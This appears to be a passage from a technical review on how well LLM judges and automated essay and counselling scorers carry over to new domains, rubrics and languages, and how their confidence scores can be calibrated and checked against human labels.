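A judge's agreement with human labels can fall in a new setting because the judge lacks the knowledge the new cases require. The developer then needs a better judge or has to supply reference answers. Agreement can also fall because the new setting has a larger share of the kinds of cases the judge has always scored less accurately, even though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. The earlier validation was accurate, but for a different mix of cases. Finally, the human labels may be noisier, which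 lowers the highest agreement any judge can reach, so the developer needs more raters or a clearer rubric.

When several judges score the same labelled cases, differences in their accuracy reflect skill rather than differences in the cases or labels. Opus 5 agreed with people on 67% of the Igbo responses and GPT-4.1 on 58%, so at least some of GPT-4.1's errors were avoidable. This comparison doesn't explain why all the judges do worse in one setting than in another.

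Researchers have to report agreement for each kind of case to detect a change in the mix. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 45% of GPT-4o's responses in Igbo and 72% of GPT-5.2's. People had labelled 4% of GPT-4o's responses and 52% of GPT-5.2's as refusals, and under the formula above, this accounts for nearly all of the difference in agreement. A developer who saw only the two agreement rates might conclude that the judge couldn't read GPT-4o's Igbo.

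Noisy labels are easier to recognise when several people rate each case in every setting. The three speakers split three ways on 14% of the Amharic responses but on only 2% of the Igbo ones, so noise may explain part of the low agreement in Amharic but is less likely to explain it in Igbo. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, three people labelled 997 responses to check the verdicts of two newer judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agreement was lowest on covert prompts, both among the people and between the people and the judges, so the judges' lower agreement with people on those prompts is not enough to show that they were less accurate there.

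None of these studies fully separates the three causes. Norman and colleagues used benchmarks that differ in subject, difficulty and type of label, so a drop in a judge's performance from one to another could come from any of these differences. Karouzos and colleagues measured agreement among people in both of their domains, but on too few items. The balanced subset in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of attack and target model. This rules out a change in the share of harmful responses as a cause, but not a change in how hard they were to recognise.

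Akinode and colleagues come closest, because they ran several judges on the same responses and used three raters throughout. Breaking down by language the labels each judge gave to refused, jailbroken and deflected responses would show whether GPT-4.1 is really worse at reading Igbo than Swahili.

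## Whether automated scoring carries over to new topics, rubrics and programmes

The studies in the previous section ran a finished judge on several sets of cases. An exam board or training programme can also fit a scoring method to human ratings. It usually has few ratings of its own, and they are expensive, so it helps to know whether ratings from another topic or programme could replace them.

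### Leaving out one domain at a time

In a leave-one-domain-out experiment, researchers fit the scoring method on rated material from several domains and test it on another, repeating this until each domain has been the test domain once. The fitting uses no ratings from the test domain, so the method cannot do well by learning the habits of that domain's raters.

A correlation of 0.5 with experts in the domain left out of training is hard to interpret alone, because some domains are harder to score than others. Researchers therefore also train the method inside that domain. They divide its cases into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, repeating this until every case has a prediction. Comparing the two correlations on the same cases shows how much lower agreement with experts is when the method is trained only on other domains.

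### Three German counselling programmes

The clearest success comes from Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*. They used 195 recorded role-plays from one German university. In 57, medical students saw a patient worried about a tick bite, in 53, medical students advised a parent hesitant about a baby's vaccinations, and in 85, trainee teachers talked with a parent about school. An expert gave each student an overall rating.

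Four LLM judges, all small open models, first read the transcript and score the student from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B each answer five general questions about qualities such as empathy and clarity. Gemma again and Granite 4.1 30B each answer eight questions drawn from the experts' own forms, such as whether the student puts the patient's feelings into words. No judge sees an expert rating. A statistical model then learns from expert ratings how to combine the 26 scores with 28 other measurements, mostly of voice and facial expression, to predict the overall rating.

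The table gives the rank correlation between predictions and expert ratings.

| Training data | Tick bites | Vaccination | Parent–teacher | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other two corpora | 0.485 | 0.517 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| The other two, cut to the size of the local training set | 0.486 | 0.426 | 0.607 | 0.506 |
| The same corpus | 0.348 | 0.380 | 0.533 | 0.420 |

Training on the other programmes beat local training by 0.113 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.157). Part of this lead is due to having more training sessions, since it falls to 0.086 when the numbers are equal. Another part may come from pooling the local predictions of five separately trained models, which can make the ranking less accurate. When Hallmen and André compared the two approaches within each fifth of the sessions, the lead was 0.065.

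For the four judges without the voice and video measurements, the same comparison gave a lead of only 0.006. These judges still reached 0.523 in the unseen corpus. Adding the measurements raised that result by 0.011, which may not be a real gain, but lowered the result of local training from 0.466 to 0.420. It is therefore safer to conclude that borrowed ratings were about as useful as local ones, not better.

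Hallmen and André also trained on one corpus at a time.

| Tested on | Trained on tick bites | Trained on vaccination | Trained on parent–teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bites | – | 0.485 | 0.488 |
| Vaccination | 0.469 | – | 0.507 |
| Parent–teacher | 0.631 | 0.608 | – |

The results depended more on the test corpus than on the training corpus. The statistical model may have learned a simple pattern that holds in all three programmes, such as that students with higher judge scores get higher ratings. If so, the judges account for most of the transfer, because they already worked in each programme without training.

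With the same model and transcripts, replacing the general questions with those from the experts' forms raised a single judge's transfer from 0.32 to 0.42. The experts' set also had more questions and a longer prompt, so the content of the questions may not explain the whole gain. Quoting the forms' descriptions of each score level added only 0.004.

The square-root rule puts the ceiling at about 0.73 for the parent–teacher conversations and about 0.9 for the two medical corpora. The predictions reached roughly four-fifths of the ceiling for the parent–teacher conversations and a little over half for the medical corpora. They still matched the expert's ranking of the medical students better than the simulated patients' ratings (0.33 and 0.47) or the students' self-ratings (0.31 and 0.29) did.

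The ranking carried over much better than the scale. Sessions that the expert rated 2 received an average prediction of 3.28, and those rated 5 received 3.94. Weighted kappa was only 0.33. A programme that offered extra help to every student with a predicted score below 3 would probably miss most of those the expert rated 2. Hallmen and André recommend using the predictions to decide which sessions to review first, and intend them for feedback rather than high-stakes decisions.

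### Why transfer was likely to work there

All three programmes belong to one university and use simulated conversations in German. The two medical programmes share a rating form and one expert. The teachers' form is based on a different theory of counselling but covers many of the same techniques, such as paraphrasing and active listening, and ends in a similar overall rating. The method had 110 to 142 expert ratings to learn from each time. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that an off-the-shelf judge can replace experts in a new field without any human ratings.

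Two choices may have made the result slightly too favourable. Hallmen and André compared different wordings of the judges' questions against expert ratings on 30 sessions, so the test ratings may have had some influence on the method. They also had to combine two rating scales, because the teacher programme switched from a five-point to a four-point scale after 24 sessions. They tried several ways of doing this and chose one partly by how an earlier version of their model performed. The choice raised that version's average correlation by about 0.03.

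Some of the local results may also be too high. When Hallmen and André kept all of an actor's sessions in the same part of the data, the local correlation for vaccination fell from 0.380 to 0.205. The locally trained model had apparently done better because its training data included the same actors.

### Essay scores and the 0.70 threshold

Essay-scoring researchers have studied transfer for longer. They call an essay question a prompt, and a test on new questions a cross-prompt test. *Activations as Features* (2025) notes that scoring models often fail to generalise to new topics, and that some researchers treat each topic as a separate domain. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) lists earlier remedies, including measuring features that don't depend on topic and training on easy essays before hard ones.

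The usual threshold for acceptable agreement between machine and human scores is a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.70. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this threshold from a 2012 report by ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL English test, on its own scoring software. The paper reviews 65 studies of LLM judges published from January 2022 to August 2025, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common judges.

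Across the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many results were below 0.70. Within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the essay collection. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average because some studies reported all their results and others only the best.

Agreement tended to be higher when the judge had a detailed rubric and example essays, and when the study used a standard public collection rather than a small classroom task. The review did not test these patterns statistically, but a school should still be wary of relying on a result from a public collection.

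### New topics under the same rubric

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) changed the topics but kept the type of test and the rubric the same. Gayed trained Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, on 480 TOEFL essays about two topics, then used it to score 12,100 essays on eight other topics. ETS's public labels for these essays show only whether human raters placed them in the low, medium or high band.

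Weighted kappa was 0.702 overall and ranged from 0.677 to 0.730 across the eight new topics. Agreement was not clearly higher on topics similar to those used in training. Gayed concludes that the judge generalises well, but these results don't show how much better it would have done on familiar topics. An earlier version reached 0.828 on the original two topics, but it used a finer scale, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

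Gayed also cites two GPT-based models that other researchers trained on 3,192 essays covering the same eight topics. They reached 0.81 on the same three bands. New topics may explain part of the difference between 0.81 and 0.702, but those models were also trained on nearly seven times as many essays.

Despite its overall kappa, the judge scored 42% of the low essays as medium, so a university using it to identify weak writers would miss those writers.

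The kappa threshold can be misleading when comparing groups. Kappa was 0.706 for Turkish speakers and 0.531 for German speakers, so the judge met the threshold only for the Turkish speakers. Yet it placed similar shares of essays in the correct band, 80% for Turkish speakers and 77% for German speakers. Kappa depends on the mix of cases, and only 1.4% of the German speakers' essays were in the low band.

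### Differences by first language

Within each band, the judge scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a 0–5 scale. It moved 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays down to medium, compared with 14% of the German speakers'. The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain these differences. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers (56 and 52), but the judge scored the Korean speakers' essays below the average for their band and the Spanish speakers' above it.

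Gayed leaves two explanations open. The judge may respond to traces of a writer's first language that fall outside the rubric, or essays in the same band may differ in quality. The high band, for example, covers scores of 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0.

The published figures fit the second explanation well. Across the 11 languages, the rank correlation between a group's share of high-band essays and the judge's scoring of that group within bands is about 0.96. Hindi speakers wrote many high-band essays and received high scores within each band, although Hindi is not a European language. Italian speakers wrote fewer high-band essays and received roughly average scores.

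The same pattern could appear if ETS's raters shared the judge's bias, so the correlation does not rule out bias. The original half-point scores, which the public collection omits, would show how far the judge and the raters disagreed. Until someone makes that comparison, an exam board has good reason to check the judge separately for each language group.

### New rubrics

A change of rubric is a harder test. *When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 argumentative essays by American pupils, each labelled by humans under six rubrics for skills such as using counterarguments and avoiding logical fallacies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two. The model was given the text of those two only at the test.

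The test had two versions. In the first, the training data included the test essays, with their human labels under the other four rubrics. In the second, both the essays and the rubrics were new to the model. The table also includes two models that received no training on the task. F1 here gives equal weight to each of the five score levels, and alpha penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

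| Judge | Test essays | Exact agreement | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama | Seen under other rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 | 0.412 |
| Trained Llama | New | 39.9% | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| Llama also trained to label shared traits | New | 43.6% | 0.403 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training | New | 49.2% | 0.410 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5, no training | New | 53.2% | 0.450 | 0.476 |

The setup in the first row is less relevant to most exam boards because it requires human labels for the same essays they want to score. Those labels may also help the model predict the score, since a pupil who does well under four rubrics will often do well under a fifth. The trained Llama model's F1 was 0.078 lower on new essays.

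The study can't show how much of the low agreement comes from the new rubrics, because no version of the model was trained on the two test rubrics. Noise in the human labels may also have lowered agreement.

Ashok Kumar and colleagues tried to improve transfer by using six traits that underlie all the rubrics, such as how clearly an essay states its claim. Training the model to label these traits raised F1 from 0.353 to 0.403. However, this was the best of four ways of using the traits, and two of the others did worse than using no traits. Alpha rose by only 0.017, so the benefit is uncertain. Without special training, GPT-5 did better than any version of the Llama model, but its agreement with the human labels was still far below what an exam would need.

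### Mathematics, science and English

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tested one grading procedure in three school subjects, using 822 answers from Massachusetts state tests and four models from 2025. The procedure involved no training. The judge received each question with its official rubric and sample answers at different score levels.

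The table shows weighted kappa with the official scores. English answers have separate marks for reading and analysis and for written expression.

| Judge | Mathematics | Science | English: reading | English: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.785 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.874 | – | 0.564 | 0.393 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.778 |

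GPT-5 was the best judge of mathematics but came third on both English marks, while Sonnet 4 was last in mathematics and first in reading. A school that chose GPT-5 for its mathematics results would get a poor judge of writing. GPT-5's writing scores reduced the squared error in estimating a pupil's true mark by only 23% compared with giving every pupil the average mark.

Tian and colleagues suggest that mathematics is easier to score because answers can be checked against a definite solution. This may explain part of the difference between subjects, but it can't explain why Haiku reached 0.778 on writing and GPT-5 only 0.495, since the noise in the human marks should be similar for both models.

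The comparison has some weaknesses. The tests included multiple-choice questions, which may have made agreement look better than it would be on written work alone. The figures also cover different numbers of answers for each model, such as 158 for GPT-5 and 255 for Haiku in science.

How well automated scoring works may depend largely on the material supplied with each question. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, score 500 stories from each of grades 6, 7 and 8. A prompt that set out the skill, the task and the evidence for each score gave weighted kappas of 0.68 to 0.73. Adding five answers to the same question, one for each score level, with an explanation of the score, raised kappa to between 0.81 and 0.89.

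Asking the model to reason step by step without this structure gave only 0.50 to 0.55. The judge, the skill and the pupils' answers were the same in every condition, so the instructions and examples alone could determine whether the judge passed the threshold. Even the best results were below the 0.94 to 0.96 reached by the two human raters. The examples need reliable human scores, so people must mark some answers to a new question before the judge can score answers to it.

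### Whether a shared construct explains the results

One explanation for the results is that a scoring method transfers when the old and new settings share a construct, which is measurement researchers' term for the quality a score is meant to represent. In the counselling study, all three programmes rated similar skills, and questions based on the experts' forms worked better than general ones. Gayed's judge was tested on new topics but with the same rubric. When Ashok Kumar and colleagues introduced rubrics for other skills, agreement was low.

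A shared construct was not enough for scoring to carry over well. In the vaccination corpus, software had assigned 16% of the speech segments to the wrong speaker. Correcting them raised the transferred correlation from 0.414 to 0.517 with the same construct. GPT-5 and Haiku got very different results when they scored written expression under the same rubric. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.89 in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, which also kept the construct fixed.

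A shared construct was not always necessary for scoring to carry over. Tian and colleagues' procedure worked well in both mathematics and science, although the two subjects call for different knowledge. Only the general method of grading carried over, and the judge relied on the rubric and sample answers for what to look for in each question.

The successful methods all had specific guidance on the quality to be scored. This guidance came from human ratings of similar work in the counselling and TOEFL studies, and from a rubric and scored answers for each question in the school tests. Ashok Kumar and colleagues gave their judges the text of each new rubric but no scored examples, which may be one reason for the low agreement. GPT-5's weak results on writing show that a judge can still score poorly with specific guidance.

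Even successful methods tended to put too many cases in the middle. Hallmen and André's predictions varied less than half as much as the expert ratings. Gayed's judge placed 60% of essays in the medium band, compared with 54% for ETS. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the worst prompt gave 59% of stories a score of 2, while human raters gave that score to 20%. Bunching scores in the middle matters most for decisions about who fails and who gets the top grade.

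The shared-construct explanation would be more useful if researchers measured the overlap between constructs before testing transfer. Otherwise, they can easily fit the explanation to any result by deciding afterwards whether the constructs were shared. To measure the overlap, experts could rate the same sample of sessions with both programmes' forms, and researchers could then calculate how closely the two sets of ratings agree after allowing for noise.

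Hallmen and André made a similar comparison within the teacher programme. Four experts rated 24 sessions for overall helpfulness, and their average correlated with the overall ratings used in the study at 0.57, or about 0.86 after correction for noise. This suggests the two ratings measured nearly the same thing. A similar check between the medical and teacher forms would have shown how much the programmes had in common before anyone trained a model.

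## Whether a judge's confidence scores carry over to a new domain

Many LLM judges can return a probability, such as 0.8, that an answer is correct. An organisation may set a cut-off, accepting answers that score at least 0.8 without human review and sending the rest to a person. Suppose 80% of the answers scored 0.8 were correct in the domain where the organisation tested the judge, but only 50% are correct in a new domain. The same cut-off will let through many more errors, and the organisation won't be able to tell from the scores alone.

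### Calibration error and two ways to reduce it

A judge is calibrated in a domain if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration error is the average distance between the two:

calibration error = average of |share correct among cases with the same score − that score|

Researchers sort a judge's confidence scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct. The result depends on the width of the bins, so many studies also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 if the verdict was correct, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better, and a judge that always gives a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

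LLM judges tend to be overconfident, as Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report. Developers can correct the scores without changing the judge, using a set of cases with known answers. Two common methods work on the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the score divided by one minus the score:

temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

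Temperature scaling pulls scores towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and pushes them away from it if T is below 1. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.1 becomes 0.25 and 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores in one direction. With a = 1 and b = −1.1, it divides the odds by three, so 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes about 0.04. This can correct a judge that is too generous overall, which temperature scaling can't do.

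Neither method changes the order of the scores as long as T and a are positive, so a judge can rank answers equally well before and after an adjustment that makes its probabilities inaccurate. A change of domain can also make the probabilities inaccurate without changing the ranking. Suppose answers scored 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 are correct 60%, 80% and 90% of the time in one domain and 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in another. Answers with higher scores are correct more often in both domains, but the scores are accurate probabilities only in the first.

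### Two domains with the same accuracy

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why it is unsafe to assume that a judge's confidence scores carry over to a new domain because the accuracy gap between the two domains is small. Accuracy here means the share of the judged answers that are correct, not the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. In the paper's example, the judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75.

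| Score | Share of answers | Correct in domain A | Correct in domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| All answers | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy is 50% in both domains, and the judge gives the same scores equally often. In A the calibration error is 0. In B it is

½ × |0.75 − 0.25| + ½ × |0.25 − 0.75| = 0.5

A team that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would keep the better half in A and the worse half in B.

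Domain B also reverses the ranking, which a team with some labelled answers would probably notice. A milder case is easier to miss. If 45% of the low-scoring answers and 55% of the high-scoring ones are correct, accuracy is still 50% and the ranking is right, but the calibration error is 0.2.

An accuracy gap can show that calibration has failed, but not that it has held. Calibration error is never smaller than the difference between the average score and the accuracy. If the scores were right on average in the old domain, it follows that

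calibration error in the new domain ≥ accuracy gap − change in the average score

If a judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 50% in a new domain while its average confidence score falls only from 0.70 to 0.65, its calibration error there is at least 0.15. Measuring this gap requires labelled answers from the new domain, which the team could use to adjust the scores instead.

### What unlabelled cases can show

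Labelling cases from a new domain is expensive, but Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration there using only unlabelled cases without further assumptions. Suppose all the new cases look alike and get the same score, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data are identical in both scenarios, so any method has to return the same probability. The best choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 either way, because any other choice is further off in one of the two scenarios.

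Unlabelled cases can be enough if only the mix of cases has changed. This requires that each kind of case is as likely to be correct in the new domain as in the old one, and that every kind found in the new domain also occurs in the old. The team can then reweight its labelled cases from the old domain:

weight = frequency of this kind of case in the new domain / its frequency in the old domain

If half the old answers were calculations and half were definitions, but 80% of the new ones are calculations, each old calculation counts 1.6 times and each old definition 0.4 times. With exact weights, the average error on the reweighted old cases equals the expected average error in the new domain, so the team can fit its adjustment without new labels. Reweighting can't help with kinds of cases that the old domain didn't contain.

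### Thirteen judges and eight domains

Afrin and Shihab then tested how well these adjustments carry over in practice. Their 13 judges saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Twelve were open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The eight domains had 40 questions each and included school mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and summaries of conversations. Two small models wrote the answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B the first set and Llama 3.2 1B the second.

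Each transfer involves a judge, an old domain and a new domain. The researchers fitted an adjustment on 24 cases from the old domain and tested it on 24 from the new one. They used the other 16 cases from the new domain to measure the accuracy gap, or to fit an adjustment directly on them. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains give 448 main transfers. Five more judges and the second set of answers bring the total to 1,176.

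The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the adjusted scores had a worse Brier score in the new domain than the judge's original scores. It counts slight and severe harm equally. The table covers the 448 main transfers.

| Adjustment | Cases used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
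| Temperature scaling | 168 from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

The paper's abstract compares the first row with the last, 0.34 with 0.09, but those rows differ in both the method and the source of the labels. With Platt scaling, using labels from the new domain reduced the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. Switching to temperature scaling without new labels reduced it to 0.13, so either change alone achieves most of the improvement in the abstract. With temperature scaling, new labels reduced the rate only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely.

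Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its shift term reflects the share of correct answers in the old domain. If 90% of the old answers were correct, it will tend to raise scores in a new domain where only 30% are correct. In a fifth of the fits on old domains, the slope a was close to zero, so nearly every answer got the same score regardless of the judge's original confidence.

Platt scaling's shift term is useful when the domain stays the same. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) fitted and tested adjustments on the same datasets. It found Platt scaling more dependable for combined scores from several judges, and temperature scaling much worse. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also favours Platt scaling, for models that revise code.

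### How much the sixteen labels achieved

Even the best adjustment left the scores nearly uninformative. Their average Brier score was 0.414 before adjustment, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and about 0.243 after temperature scaling on 16 new labels. Much of the improvement may come from pulling overconfident scores towards 0.5, which makes them less misleading but doesn't help tell good answers from bad ones. A low harm rate is also easy to achieve when the original scores are this poor.

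The harm rate of 0.09 comes from fewer independent results than the 448 transfers suggest. An adjustment fitted on the new domain doesn't depend on the old domain, so each of the 64 combinations of judge and new domain is counted seven times. The harm rate corresponds to six of those 64 combinations.

Reusing an adjustment from an old domain hurt better judges more. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters that Afrin and Shihab added later had an average Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling from an old domain worsened that score by 0.018 on average and was harmful in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling from an old domain worsened its score by 0.052, while using 16 new labels improved it by the same amount and was not harmful in any domain. This is the most encouraging result for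 using labels from the new domain, but it comes from one judge and 24 test cases per domain.

Adjusting the scores also moves cases across a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the decisions got worse by the researchers' measure. A team that adjusts its scores has to choose its cut-off again.

### Whether the accuracy gap predicts failure

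Across the main transfers, the accuracy gap correlated at 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling (interval −0.09 to 0.55). Larger gaps tended to go with worse results, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no relationship. On the second set of answers, the correlation was 0.09 (interval −0.11 to 0.34).

Part of the weakness may come from measuring the gap on so few cases. The researchers estimated accuracy from 16 cases in each domain, so the difference between two accuracies near 50% is uncertain by about 35 percentage points either way. A gap measured on hundreds of cases might predict failure better, but the two-domain example shows that the gap alone could never be enough.

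A more direct check, the Brier score of the judge's original scores on the 16 new cases, did better. It helped predict how far off the adjusted scores would be on both sets of answers. Afrin and Shihab also devised a formal test that rejects an adjustment when the labels show that its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. In simulations with 1,024 labelled cases per domain and a limit of 0.1, the test rejected only 13% of the adjustments that exceeded the limit. They conclude that labels are usually better used to fit the adjustment.

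The average Brier score was 0.362 with or without reweighting. The weights came from a classifier that compared the wording of old and new questions. It separated them almost perfectly, so it identified no old questions as similar to the new ones and gave all the old ones about equal weight. Reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 on artificial data designed to need it. Afrin and Shihab infer that the real domains overlapped too little for reweighting to help, at least in wording. However, they had only 24 old and 16 new questions per comparison and did not use separate data to fit and apply the classifier, so it might have separated even two samples from the same domain.

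### Limits of the experiment

With 40 cases per domain, the result of any single transfer is mostly noise, and only the averages are informative. The judges were mostly small and old, and the answers came from even smaller models. The researchers labelled the answers by rule rather than by hand, for example by running the code or comparing the last number in a solution with the right one. The rule was inconclusive for 65% of the summaries, so Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had also written the first set of answers, was used to label those as correct or incorrect. When the researchers kept only the six domains with clear rules, the correlation with the accuracy gap was similar, at 0.29.

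The judges also received at most 300 characters of each answer. Mathematical solutions and programs are often longer, so the judges may not have seen the part that decided whether the answer was correct. This could explain some of the very poor original scores. The study also covers only right-or-wrong answers, whereas examiners often award partial credit.

### Newer judges on three benchmarks

A second study qualifies the result for small numbers of local labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no text, alongside judges such as GPT-6 Astra. Confidence here is the probability a judge gives to its own verdict. The researchers fitted temperature scaling for JEV on a few labelled cases from each of three benchmarks, then tested the scaling on other cases from the same benchmark. They measured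 performance by log loss, where lower is better, which penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Benchmark | Labelled cases | T | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

Local labels made the scores worse on two of the three. This is compatible with the other study, because JEV's original scores were already close to calibrated on those two, with errors of 0.01 and 0.03, and estimating T from so few cases adds error. A handful of labels is more likely to help when the original scores are far off.

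The adjustment may have improved JEV's log loss on HaluEval partly by making JEV less confident about answers that the benchmark had mislabeled, in which case that part of the gain is not a real improvement. A researcher rechecked 26 answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the benchmark, and found that the evidence did not support the benchmark's label for 24 of them.

A temperature fitted on one benchmark could transfer badly to another. The value fitted on RewardBench changes a confidence of 0.95 to 0.99, while the value fitted on HaluEval changes it to 0.66.

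Without adjustment, a confidence cut-off of 0.9 was safe on both preference benchmarks for only some judges. The table shows the share of verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 that were wrong. That share would be 10% or less for a calibrated judge.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
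| JEV | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 18.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra made confident errors about equally often on RewardBench, but Gemini made five times as many as GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench. A team that had tested both only on RewardBench would have missed this difference.

On some tasks, even a strict confidence cut-off doesn't filter out a judge's errors. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general answers contained invented facts, without giving them any evidence to check against. The judges matched the human labels on 54% to 56% of the answers, where guessing would give 50%, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Errors in the labels could account for some of this gap. JEV's confidence was no higher when its verdicts matched the labels than when they didn't, so raising the cut-off would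 not have helped.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

Developers who can access a model's internal activations can use them to estimate its confidence instead of asking the model. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict from a judge's activations whether its verdict was right. Using eight open judges, they trained the probes on one collection of labelled comparisons and tested them on JudgeBench and RewardBench.

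On JudgeBench, the probes had a lower calibration error than the judges' stated confidence for all eight judges, though the difference was negligible for one. On RewardBench, the probes had a higher error for all eight. For Llama 70B, the probe's error was 0.025 on correctness questions from the training collection. On the two new benchmarks, the probe's error was 0.077 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence, and 0.067 on RewardBench, compared with 0.045.

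The researchers explain that the probes give cautious confidence scores, which suit difficult cases, whereas the judges give high confidence scores nearly everywhere, which happens to be about right on an easy benchmark. They argue that caution is better in medicine or law, where a confident error can do serious harm. But scores that are too low also send more cases to human reviewers than necessary, and how well calibrated the probes are still depends on how difficult the new domain is.

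It is uncertain how far results from small open judges apply to the strongest current models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that for leading proprietary models released after 2025, stated confidence has become more useful than the probabilities the model assigns to its output words. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that larger models and more reasoning generally improve calibration, but that newer models are not always better calibrated. A new model's confidence scores therefore still need to be checked.

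### Checking the scores in the new domain

A judge's confidence scores carry over more easily when the new domain is closer to the original. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) set a confidence threshold using answers from one group of chatbots, then applied it to answers from different chatbots on the same task. The judge's agreement with people stayed at the promised level more than 90% of the time.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) treats transfer as an assumption to test. A team adjusts the judge's scores in one setting, labels a small sample in the new one, and checks whether the adjusted scores match the true outcomes on average. If they don't, the team refits the adjustment. This test is enough for estimating an average, but domain B in the example above would pass it because its average score and its accuracy are both 50%. The paper suggests a stricter version that repeats the comparison within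 each range of scores. In domain B, this would show that the low scores are 0.5 too low and the high scores are 0.5 too high.

Sixteen labels are too few to check the judge's accuracy above a confidence cut-off, the range that matters most when using one. If eight of the 16 cases fall above the cut-off and the judge gets all eight right, its true error rate there could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

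## How many human reviews are needed, and of which cases

Human reviewers can rate a random sample of cases, which shows how far off the LLM judge's average score is and lets a team correct it. They can also correct individual cases that are escalated to them because the judge's confidence is low or the case meets a set rule.

Reviewing a random sample doesn't replace reviewing the hardest cases, or vice versa. If examiners re-mark a random 65 of 2,000 scripts, the exam board gets a better estimate of the average mark, but the other 1,935 students keep the judge's mark. If examiners instead re-mark the 200 scripts that were hardest for the judge, they correct many wrong marks. But those scripts aren't typical, so an estimate of the average based on them will be misleading unless the board adjusts for how it chose them.

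### Correcting an average with a random sample

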